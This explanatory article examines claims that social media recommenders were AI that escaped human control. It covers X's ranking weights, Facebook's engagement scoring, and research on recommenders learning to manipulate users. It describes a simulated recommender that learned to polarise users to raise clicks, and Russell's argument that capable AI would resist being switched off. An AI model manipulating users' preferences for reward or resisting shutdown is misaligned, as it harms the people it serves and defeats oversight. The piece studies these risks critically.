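# Uncontrolled AI and social media algorithms as risks to civilisation

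## The argument and the terms it uses

Social media platforms carry far more posts than anyone could read, so they use software called recommender systems to choose which posts, videos or products each user sees, and in what order. Since the late 2010s, several writers have argued that recommender systems were the first AI systems to escape effective human control, and that more capable AI could repeat the failure with far worse results. The best known are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Yuval Noah Harari, a historian; and Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the social effects of technology. Their versions of the argument differ in ways that affect what would count as evidence for it.

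### How the claim developed

The most quoted version of the claim comes from Russell's *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book about keeping AI under human control. In the passage, whose opening Philosophies of Life reprints, Russell concedes that the algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" but points out that they "directly influence billions of people". Companies typically design them to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell holds that such an algorithm learns to change what people like, rather than just showing them what they already like, because it is easier to choose items that a more predictable user will click on. He quickly moves from there to the consequences, among which he lists the resurgence of fascism, the dissolution of the social contract that underpins democracies and perhaps the end of the European Union and NATO. He then asks readers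 to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

Russell repeated the argument in 2021 in the Reith Lectures, an annual BBC radio series. Leszkiewicz (2021), in *This year's Reith Lectures ask*, quoted him as saying that these algorithms have "more power over people's cognitive intake than any dictator in human history". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a paper written after the book, Russell is just as firm that the algorithms learn to manipulate people, but he is more careful about the damage. Instead of the end of NATO, he writes that the effect "may be contributing to growing polarization and extremism".

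The phrase "first contact" comes from *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a New York Times essay published in March 2023, the month OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. In it, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) wrote that social media "was the first contact between A.I. and humanity, and humanity lost". (Aza Raskin is also a co-founder of Harris's centre.) They argued that the AI behind news feeds was primitive and only selected among things people had made, yet was enough to increase polarisation, undermine mental health and unravel democracy. They called large language models, which generate their own text, the "second contact". They described language as the operating system of human culture, the medium of law, money and religion as well as conversation, and argued that a machine that masters language can therefore reach all of them. They attributed the harm from feeds to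 the selection of whatever drew the most reaction, and did not rely on Russell's mechanism.

Harris dates his own version of the argument earlier, to about 2015. In an April 2026 podcast, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he recalled going to an effective altruism conference around that time and finding people preoccupied with hypothetical AI. He thought they were missing "a big runaway AI" that already existed and was "maximizing for a narrow goal at the expense of the whole". He now calls social media "baby AI", and says it has produced the most anxious and depressed generation in living memory and broken down shared reality. "Literally everything that we said was going to happen happened," he said. Harris is a campaigner recalling an event some eleven years later, and he does not separate the claim that anxiety and polarisation rose from the claim that feeds made them rise.

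Harari's emphasis has shifted from social media feeds to AI that produces language. In a 2025 lecture at Keio University in Tokyo, according to a blog summary by robertyjlai (2026), *AI 與人類信任危機*, he still blamed platform algorithms for recommending lies and hatred to millions of people because it was profitable. But he gave more weight to a difference between AI and earlier inventions: a nuclear reactor cannot decide to invent the next generation of reactors, whereas an AI system can make decisions and devise new weapons without human involvement. In July 2026, InternetUA's *Харарі попередив про нову загрозу ШІ* (2026) reported an Oxford lecture in which he predicted that machines would produce a growing share of the verbal thoughts in people's heads, much as factories now make most furniture. He did not think this was bad in itself; the danger he saw was that people would identify with those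 thoughts. The same month he told El País that AI "could be a great manipulative psychopath", which Jiménez Barca (2026) used as the headline of the interview, *Yuval Noah Harari*. In October, The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) quoted him in its headline as saying "Fascism isn't the worst-case scenario. Fascism is still human". These are predictions about future AI, so data on what feeds did between 2010 and 2020 cannot confirm them.

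### The premises

Underneath the different tellings lies one argument, with six premises:

1. AI systems maximise a measurable stand-in for what people want.
2. They affect very large numbers of people.
3. The effects harm society.
4. The people responsible for the systems do not correct them, or cannot.
5. More capable AI has the same fault and more power.
6. The result could be damage to a whole civilisation.

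Researchers call the stand-in in premise 1 a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system maximises in place of what its designers or users want. A platform cannot observe whether a post informed someone or whether they were glad to have seen it, but it can record clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time, collectively called engagement. Proxies are much older than computers. Russell's paper cites a comparison by the computer scientist Daniel Hillis between AI systems that nobody can control and fossil-fuel companies that maximise profit in ways that harm humanity's future.

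Russell supports this premise with a general argument about what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This works in simulated chess, where winning is the only goal. He argues that outside such settings people are very unlikely to specify the objective completely and correctly, and that a more capable machine does more damage when it pursues the wrong one.

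Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what the people it serves or affects want. The definition does not specify whose wants count when people disagree. A feed that keeps someone scrolling past midnight may be what the company's shareholders want but not what the user wants the next morning. Most of Harris's criticism of social media concerns this conflict between companies and users, which changing what companies are paid for would address. Russell argues that the software found a strategy that nobody, including its designers, had asked for. If he is right, a well-meaning company could have the same problem.

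The least disputed part of the argument is that recommender systems reach billions of people. This scale makes small effects worth worrying about, since a slight push on each of a billion people might move an election, but it does not show that the push is harmful. Luke Thorburn, a researcher at King's College London, says in Computing's *Social media*, an article on the design of recommenders, that they can be "incredibly helpful" to some communities, including academics, and that many people prefer engagement-based feeds to chronological ones in certain contexts. Premise 3 therefore needs separate evidence of net harm.

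Premise 5 extends the argument from feeds to advanced AI by analogy. A feed selects posts that people have written, while a language model generates text itself. An AI agent goes further by carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with limited human direction. The word "agent" causes some confusion here because Russell's textbook sense is much broader and covers anything that perceives and acts, even a thermostat. A feed is an agent only in the textbook sense, so calling social media a rogue agent can sound like a bigger claim than it is.

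Specialists call the damage in premise 6 a civilisational-scale risk, meaning a risk of human extinction, of social collapse across much of the world, or of a lasting loss of human self-government. Harari and colleagues describe the loss of self-government at most length. They imagine a "curtain of illusions" that people might never tear away or even notice, and that would require no robots or shooting. To argue that extinction should also be taken seriously, they cite a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI researchers. By the essay's account, half of them put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. A survey of researchers' beliefs cannot show that they have any means of knowing this probability.

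Premises 1 to 4 are about existing systems, so researchers can test them now, while premises 5 and 6 are largely about future systems. The two groups depend on each other less than the rhetoric of first and second contact suggests. Russell's case about advanced AI would survive even if feeds turned out to be nearly harmless, because it rests on how hard it is to specify objectives. His paper quotes Alan Turing predicting in 1951, half a century before anyone built a news feed, that machines would at some stage take control. If feeds did everything Harris says they did, someone would still have to show that language models and agents share the fault, since engineers build and train them differently. The history of feeds can still provide a precedent for how companies and governments behave when a profitable AI system does harm that is spread thinly over many people.

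### Three meanings of "uncontrolled"

Harari and colleagues warn against releasing "uncontrolled A.I." into society and do not say what the adjective means. Writers on the subject use it for at least three different conditions, which call for different remedies:

- **Nobody fully understands the system.** Its makers know what they told it to maximise but cannot say in detail what it has learned or predict its effects.
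- **Nobody has the incentive to correct it.** The people who could change it do well out of leaving it alone.
- **Nobody is able to correct it.** People can no longer reliably correct, restrain or switch off the system. Specialists reserve the term "loss of control" for this condition.

Recommender systems plausibly fit the description of a system that nobody fully understands. They learn from the recorded behaviour of enormous numbers of people, and an engineer who knows a system's objective may still not know how pursuing it affects a country's politics over ten years. Outsiders understand even less because platforms guard their recommenders closely, as Computing notes. But secrecy is a separate and easier problem, because a law could compel disclosure.

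Harris presses the incentive problem hardest. In the Singju Post transcript he quotes the investor Charlie Munger: "If you show me the incentives, I'll show you the outcome." Platforms that sell attention to advertisers compete for it, and a company that gave up engagement would lose revenue. Russell is more forgiving of the companies than one might expect. *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a short summary of the lectures, records the point that corporations have been likened to "profit-maximising algorithms" and that blaming them is silly when "we're the ones who wrote the rules". Governments could rewrite those rules, but the 2023 essay argues that they had not done so because too many social, economic and political institutions had become entangled with social media.

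Neither condition means that people can't correct a feed. A company can change its recommender's objective, go back to showing the newest posts first, or turn the recommender off, and the software will not resist. Alternatives already work. Mastodon, a donation-funded social network, shows the newest posts first, and Twitter's Community Notes publishes a fact-check only after contributors with different points of view have rated it helpful. Russell acknowledged in the Reith Lectures, as quoted by Computing, that such simple algorithms "cannot even protect themselves", and added, "fortunately they have corporations for that".

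A defender of the stronger claim could argue that being able to turn off engagement ranking makes no difference if nobody ever will. This has some merit, since a platform that dropped it alone might lose users to a rival, and a government that banned it would face voters who like their feeds. But these obstacles are commercial and political, and people sometimes overcome such obstacles. Russell fears a different kind of obstacle with advanced AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective can be expected to acquire resources and defend itself against interference, because being stopped would prevent it from achieving the objective. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain what people want and must learn it from how people behave. Under certain assumptions, such a machine has no reason to prevent people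 from switching it off, because their wish to do so is evidence of what they want. The history of social media feeds doesn't test Russell's prediction or his proposed solution.

The conditions can lead to one another, though, and this is probably the most useful point in the comparison. A company with no incentive to correct a system may keep extending it, and society may keep building around it, until it can no longer be corrected. Harris thinks competition is already pushing AI developers in this direction. According to the same robertyjlai summary, Harari told his Keio audience that the heads of leading AI firms admit the danger and would like to slow down, but say they cannot because they do not trust their rivals to do the same. If that is accurate, the clearest similarity between social media companies and AI developers is their incentives, whatever the differences in their software.

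### AI and public opinion in late 2026

The systems at issue have changed a great deal since the "first contact" essay. In early 2023, Harris was alarmed by the prospect that GPT-4 would pass the bar exam. In April 2026 his podcast host, Sam Harris, described a model that its developer, Anthropic, had judged unsafe for general release and was sharing with companies such as Microsoft, because it could find software flaws that human programmers had missed for decades. Models have improved further since then, and by late 2026 companies routinely used them as agents. Pew Research Center (2026) found that roughly one American adult in four uses a chatbot every day, and that the share who use chatbots at all has risen substantially since the summer of 2024.

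People have not grown fonder of AI as they have used it more. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In Pew's, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one; in 2021 it had been about two to one. A Quinnipiac poll of September 2026 asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight per cent said very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, or 73 per cent in all. Roser concludes from this that most Americans believe there is such a risk, which is fair so long as "risk" covers small chances, since someone who puts the danger at one in a hundred could sensibly answer "somewhat concerned".

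Polls give fairly clear evidence of whether voters would back attempts to correct AI systems, though not of whether the six premises are true. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a survey of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in late September. Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too quickly, 8 per cent said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 76 per cent to 54. But eight in ten adults wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control, and the parties hardly differed on this. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39 per cent said neither could be trusted to handle it well.

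## How feeds rank posts by predicted engagement

A platform's managers may want advertising revenue, contented users or a healthier public life, but these goals don't help them decide which of two posts to show a user first. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, makes this point in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. Platforms therefore settled on engagement, which they can record for every post in the feed by tracking whether the user replied or stopped scrolling.

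Almost every large platform ranks posts mainly by how likely the user is to engage with them, though each measures engagement differently. According to Narayanan, YouTube predicts how long someone will watch a video. TikTok appears to give a lot of weight to whether people watch to the end, which may be why videos under 15 seconds still dominate there even though the company lifted its length limit.

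### One refresh of X's feed

X, formerly Twitter, offers the clearest view of how this works because it published much of the code behind For You, its default feed, on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that earlier releases had contained mostly a demonstration version of the ranking model, while this one included the weights X gives each kind of response. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, expected people to be "fairly shocked" by how much the company was releasing, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

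When a user refreshes the feed, the software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. One component, Thunder, supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, searches the rest of the platform for posts that suit the user's past behaviour. The software then removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

Phoenix is also the ranking model. X's documentation describes it as a transformer (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) based on Grok, the company's language model. For each candidate post, it estimates the probability that this particular user will respond in each of dozens of ways, such as liking the post, replying to it, reposting it, copying its link, muting its author or reporting it. It also estimates how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

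The software combines the forecasts into a single score by multiplying each probability by a weight and adding up the results:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

Suppose a platform counts only likes, with a weight of 1, and replies, with a weight of 10. Angry replies count as much as friendly ones. Post A is a photograph of a harbour. The user has a 10 per cent chance of liking it and a 1 per cent chance of replying, so it scores 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20. Post B is a rude remark about cyclists, with a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 5 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.54. Post B ranks above post A, although the user is less than half as likely to like it.

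Those weights are invented, but X's real ones had the same ratio in August. Antipov gives the main figures:

| Predicted response | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or sending by private message | 5 |
| Sharing by copied link | 20 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
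| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The last figure started a rumour that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X's engineers added a correction to the code the next day. The weight multiplies the chance that this viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has already received. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a very large weight it would hardly affect the score.

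Even a small predicted chance that the user will report a post can lower its score a good deal. Under X's August figures, post A scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.27. If Phoenix also predicted a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report for post B, which is far above the average, B would lose 0.234 and fall to 0.036, well below post A. The formula therefore favours posts that are likely to make people argue, unless they are also likely to be reported.

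*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, describes in order the steps that follow scoring. An author's second post keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third about 44 per cent, with a floor of 25 per cent, so that one prolific account cannot fill the feed. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. It may lift one post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place, and it spreads out similar posts. X then selects fifty posts, and a separate set of safety rules removes some of them, more strictly for accounts the user does not follow. The user receives 35. In the final step, the software inserts advertisements and can reorder posts to suit them.

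X keeps changing the weights. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code with the help of Anthropic's Claude, reported its state in early December 2026 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The penalty for "not interested" had grown in four steps from 43.2 to 55.72, a rise of 29 per cent. The weight of a like had risen by 42 per cent over the same period, to 0.708, so the penalty had fallen from the equivalent of about 86 likes to 79.

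The change since 2023 is larger. When Twitter first published its ranking formula that year, a reply had the same weight as 27 reposts or 54 likes, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* by CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University. By August 2026, an ordinary reply counted for ten likes. X had by then added a bonus for original posts between people who follow each other, which raised the reply weight from 5 to 20, so it still weighted replies heavily but favoured those between mutual followers.

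### What X left out

According to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, X withheld the trained parameters of Phoenix, the prompts for its AI classifiers, the advertising auction and the method it uses to compile a user's history. It also replaced several cutoffs in its safety rules with a dummy value, 9.99.

The trained parameters matter most because only they could show which posts the model predicts people will reply to. The published weights show only how much a predicted reply counts towards a post's ranking. If Phoenix had learned to predict more replies to one party's politicians, their posts would rise and the public code would not show why. Researchers at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg had a similar worry about a less complete release in January 2026. Their *Code of X's Algorithm Published* questioned whether the code would settle accusations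 that X favours its owner, Elon Musk, and accounts close to his views, since it was unclear what part Grok played in the ranking. The August release addressed some of the complaints about the January release, but not this one.

Outsiders also cannot confirm that X's servers run the code it has published, as several Slashdot readers objected. Mick found a small example of this in December. X had begun to label posts that solicit replies, and according to its notes on the code, such posts would get no credit for predicted replies. The public version lacked the final switch for this rule, so Mick could only guess that it was on.

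The code is good evidence of what X's feed maximises. Researchers have to study real feeds to find out which posts this ranks highest and whether people are glad to see them.

### Where engagement and preference part

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Smitha Milli and colleagues studied about 800 Twitter users in early 2023. They compared the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm chose for each user with the ten that a chronological feed would have shown. Among political tweets, 62 per cent of those chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, against 52 per cent in the chronological feed, and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other political side, against 38 per cent. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they did not prefer its political ones.

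These gaps are large enough to matter, but smaller than the term "outrage machine" suggests. Even in the chronological feed, which the algorithm doesn't rank, more than half the political tweets were angry.

The audit also found that Musk's account gained by far the most, with 1,236 more appearances in the engagement feed than in the chronological one. The runner-up gained 144. News organisations lost the most, led by Reuters with 518 fewer appearances and the New York Times with 394 fewer. CNN and Fox News both lost about 200 or more, so the losses were not limited to one political side. Part of the loss is probably due to the chronological baseline, which favours accounts that post often, and news agencies post around the clock.

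Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises a paper by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers surveyed 715 X users with a standard psychological scale of 19 values, ranging from humility to hedonism. They then used the same scale to score the posts in each person's For You feed and in their Following feed, which shows accounts they chose. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be promoted into For You than posts that matched them. The team also found that people engage more with content they disagree with, which would explain the result, since X treats a reply as a sign of interest whatever its tone.

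24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026) reported that all 715 participants were American and that the effect was stronger among Democrats. The researchers scored the mismatch between posts and users' values. 24matins, like many outlets, described the finding as one about anger, but a post can clash with someone's values without enraging them. Stanford HAI reports the direction of the effect but not its size, so its account doesn't show whether the typical feed is slightly or badly out of line with its user's values.

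The comparison may also overstate the effect of engagement ranking. People tend to follow accounts they find agreeable, so even randomly chosen posts from strangers would probably be further from a user's values than the Following feed is. The finding about what people engage with is harder to explain this way.

An earlier experiment avoided the problem by reordering posts already in people's feeds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used a language model to label posts on X by the same 19 values, then reranked them by the values each participant wanted to see. The new order did not correlate with X's. The most prominent values in X's ordering were hedonism and stimulation, which scored 8.9 and 7.1 out of a maximum of about 42. The study concludes that current ranking does not reflect what users want from a feed. That may be slightly overstated, because X had already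 selected these posts from thousands of others, and that selection could have partly reflected users' values even if the ordering did not.

People seem to be aware of the difference. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults who put together news feeds for imaginary users clearly distinguished the posts that would draw the most engagement from those an ideal feed should put first. They also judged the feed as a whole, for instance by whether it balanced different perspectives. A formula that scores each post separately can't account for such preferences, although later steps, such as X's spreading out of similar posts, can partly address them.

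### Facebook's 2018 experiment with "meaningful" engagement

Facebook had already tried to make engagement a better proxy. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and relatives, over passively viewing videos and news. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result and said the change would be good for their well-being.

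In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied before she left the company. They described a points system much like the formula above. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned thirty. Facebook's researchers warned that this rewarded outrage, and that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe had told the company that they were publishing more attacks on their opponents because the new system favoured such posts. Staff proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts it predicted would pass through long chains of resharing. Facebook did so for some civic and health content, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was reluctant to go further if it would reduce meaningful social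 interactions.

Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before the company existed. It also said that people will find ways to exploit any ranking system and that the company had taken steps to limit the damage.

The reply is partly fair. The leaked documents contain warnings from employees and testimony from politicians, who may have wanted someone to blame for their own tactics, and neither can show how much the change added to polarisation. The documents are much better evidence about Facebook's choice of proxy. The company wanted to measure something more worthwhile than time spent, used comments and reshares to stand for it, and learned from its own staff that anger produced plenty of both. According to the memo, its chief executive then judged a remedy partly by how much it would lower the measure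 that had caused the concern.

Facebook's parent company, Meta, says the feed now uses thousands of signals to predict what each user will find most interesting. Many of these are still likes, shares and comments.

### What engagement gets right

Ranking by engagement has some merit because engagement often tracks interest. Someone who watches all of a long video about mending a boiler probably wanted to mend one. Participants in Milli's study were slightly more satisfied overall with the tweets the algorithm chose, and the problems were with political tweets, which are only part of what people read. Behavioural data also covers everyone who uses a feed, while most people never fill in a questionnaire about theirs.

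Platforms also change the proxy when it fails badly enough. Narayanan recounts that until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and misleading or sexualised thumbnails spread across the site. YouTube then switched to watch time, which misleading thumbnails do less to increase. X has made several such changes. Besides penalising posts that users are likely to reject and labelling those that fish for replies, it has begun to use Grok to remove accounts from its creator payment scheme if they solicit engagement (Hutchinson, 2026, *X updates its engagement bait detection*). In October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that Musk was promising models that better predict how long people view a post and whether they finish reading it.

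Most of these fixes replace one measure of behaviour with another, but behaviour does not always show what people like, since they sometimes read to the end of things they hate. Platforms can use surveys to ask people directly, and X's code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for a survey when there is one to show. The benefit depends on how much the answers influence the ranking.

Ranking posts by what people say they want would have drawbacks too. Epstein warns that his team's browser extension, which reorders a feed by the user's stated values, could produce feeds that merely echo personal tastes. When Milli and colleagues explored ranking by stated preference, they found less anger and hostility but possibly more of an echo chamber. Anyone who believes that citizens should meet opposing views therefore has some reason to be glad that feeds don't simply follow stated preferences, though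 a post chosen because it will start a quarrel is a poor way to learn what the other side thinks.

Narayanan warns against blaming code alone. He compares platforms to road networks, where adding a road can slow down traffic as a whole. In his view, saying that "people on Twitter are too negative", or that Twitter's algorithm rewards negativity, describes only half of a process in which users and the algorithm affect each other. Even the company can find the results hard to predict. In one of his simulations of how a post spreads, making users 10 per cent less likely to see it hardly affected its reach, while a 20 per cent reduction cut its reach tenfold.

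This makes it harder to attribute everything that appears in a feed to the ranking formula, but the formula also influences what people post, because creators learn what it rewards and write accordingly. Narayanan cites research that American politicians became less civil online because incivility won them attention. Milli's audit compared two ways of selecting from the same supply of tweets, written by people who had already spent years adapting to the algorithm. Some of the anger in the chronological feed may therefore also result from engagement ranking, in which case the gap of ten percentage points understates the algorithm's influence. The formula scores one response to one post, so it doesn't show how much readers change along with writers, or whether a recommender can learn to change them because doing so increases engagement.

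## Whether a recommender learns to change its users

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that people with extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on. If a recommender gains by making its users more predictable, as he claims, it may also gain by making them more extreme.

A recommender might get more clicks from users whose tastes are more predictable. Suppose one user clicks on 45 per cent of left-wing posts and 45 per cent of right-wing ones, while another clicks on 90 per cent of left-wing posts and no right-wing ones. If both see an even mixture of posts, they click equally often. But a recommender that can predict their tastes can show the second user only left-wing posts and get 90 clicks per hundred, while the first user gives it 45 whatever it shows. Changing the first user's tastes to match the second's would therefore double the clicks it gets from that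 user.

A simpler explanation for a feed full of extreme posts is that they get clicks immediately. Users might still grow more extreme from reading them, but as a by-product. On Russell's account, the recommender shows some posts because of how they will change the user, and it would show different ones if posts had no effect on anybody. A commenter in the online discussion thread *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?* asked whether training would still produce a recommender that shows extreme content if that content did not make people more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term.

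A better measure of what users want would remove much of the harm if it is a by-product. But if the recommender has found a strategy that works by changing people, more advanced AI could presumably find more effective ones.

### Why the time horizon matters

Researchers often describe recommendation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of making one choice after another. It has five parts:

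- **States:** what the system has on record at each moment, such as the user's recent clicks.
- **Actions:** the posts it can show next.
- **Transitions:** the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action.
- **Reward:** a number for each outcome, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click.
- **Discount factor:** a number from 0 to 1, written γ, that sets how much later rewards count.

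The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

total = reward₀ + γ × reward₁ + γ² × reward₂ + …

When γ is 0, every term after the first disappears, and the system is a myopic learner that counts only the immediate reward. When γ is close to 1, it is a long-horizon learner that also counts later rewards its present choice makes possible. If γ is 0.9, a click ten posts from now is worth about a third of a click now.

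A hypothetical left-wing user clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of right-wing ones, so 30 left-wing posts yield 12 clicks. But right-wing posts might irritate this user, and each one might multiply the click rate for left-wing posts by 1.1, up to a ceiling of 75 per cent. If the recommender starts with seven right-wing posts, they yield only 0.7 clicks but raise the left-wing rate to the ceiling. The other 23 posts, all left-wing, then yield 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18. The recommender gets about 50 per cent more clicks by first making the user more partisan.

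A myopic learner counts only the immediate reward, so it has no incentive to change its users. If a user has a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a right-wing one, it shows the left-wing post, even if a single right-wing post would double the user's click rate for life. Click-through, the objective in Russell's account, is myopic if read literally. A system that maximises it may change people, but planning to do so would not increase its reward. His claim therefore holds only if some part of the system rewards later results.

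### Hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied what happens when a second process, which could lie outside the recommender, selects among learners that each optimise only for immediate reward. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a system's users or data caused by the system's own outputs. A news recommender can cause it by driving some kinds of user away or by altering what the remaining users like. The shift need not be bad. A collision alarm that makes drivers brake also changes its own data, as its designers intended.

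Krueger and his co-authors say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour would improve its performance. They call the incentive hidden when the system would not learn the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. A myopic recommender may therefore have a hidden incentive to change its users. They worried that engineers could accidentally reveal this incentive by adding an outer loop, a process that compares the results of several learners and keeps the best. They used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and, at intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth.

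In one test, each learner played a game against its own past self. "Defecting" earned half a point more in the current round than "cooperating" but lost a full point in the next one. Myopic learners should always defect, and without an outer loop they almost always did. With the outer loop and a large population, they often cooperated. Learners that happened to cooperate had better scores when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them, even though nothing had made any individual learner look ahead. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it stands for any sacrifice now that brings a gain later, like the seven right-wing posts.

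One result suggests that setting the discount factor to zero is not a reliable safeguard. The researchers tested Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will bring, with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because the algorithm usually repeated its last move, it was often cooperating again when the reward for its previous cooperation arrived, and it wrongly credited that reward to the current move.

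The same researchers then simulated a news service in which showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article used the service more. Users' interests were therefore certain to shift somewhat, and the experiment tested whether an outer loop would increase that shift. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests moved faster and further. The extra shift appeared only in learners that were more than about 60 per cent accurate, while in weaker learners the outer loop slightly reduced the overall shift. The researchers also tried rotating learners among separate copies of the environment so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple games but failed in the news service.

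Technology companies run a kind of outer loop when they test versions of a recommender on different groups of users and keep the version that performs best. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting from three days to three months. The companies care about results over quarters or years, which they extrapolate from these short tests. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026) lists changes to Instagram's ranking of short videos and the effect of each on the number of sessions and daily users.

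In an ordinary test of this kind, each version serves its own group of users, so its results include the effects of any change it makes in them before the test ends. But selection by companies is much weaker than selection by Krueger's outer loop, which could copy a successful learner's entire set of parameters every few steps. A company mostly chooses among changes that its engineers have thought of, and a two-week test cannot directly reward an effect that takes a year.

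### Simulations of user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied the more direct case, in which the recommender itself has a long horizon. Reinforcement learning means training by reward, and user tampering is a learned strategy of changing users' preferences because changed users yield more reward. They define it with a comparison much like the commenter's, between the policy the recommender learned and the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same state, the recommender is exploiting user tampering.

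The theoretical argument begins with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photographs. The system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Her opinions therefore affect the system's reward even though the system never represents them. Reading can also change opinions, so a recommendation can affect later clicks by changing what the user thinks. A system that learns to maximise long-term reward can exploit this effect without any model of what an opinion is.

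Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, each shown a feed of 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources, to test whether a recommender would learn to change its users. The "strong left" user clicked on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of the others, like the user in the worked example. The "moderate left" user clicked on 30 per cent of left-wing posts, 25 per cent of centrist ones and 10 per cent of right-wing ones. Two right-wing users mirrored these, and the fifth user was a centrist. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user saw a post from the opposing side, the simulation multiplied that user's click rate for their own side's posts by a random factor that averaged more than 1, with click rates capped at 75 per cent. The recommender used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999, which gave the last click almost as much weight as the first.

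The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although few of them got clicks. An outsider who saw only this phase might have praised the feed for exposing people to opposing views. For the rest of the session it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the user now clicked on more often. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped. The centrist user, whom no post could polarise, got posts that suited their tastes. The same phases appeared with four users the recommender had not been trained on, and again when the researchers retrained it.

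Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulation. They cite research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, but they devised the simplified rule about click rates themselves. They chose a basic form of Q-learning because, unlike the "deep" version suited to large platforms, it provably converges on the best policy. The experiment therefore shows that tampering was the best policy in their artificial world and that trial and error could find it, but it is not evidence that real users respond like the simulated ones.

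The researchers also compared the learned policy with a simple one that showed posts at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. They found it alarming that training had settled on tampering when the simple policy, which had no plan to tamper, earned a similar reward. But this also suggests that a company could give up tampering without losing much reward. The simple policy would still have done some harm, since about three of its ten random posts would have come from the opposing side and polarised the user by chance.

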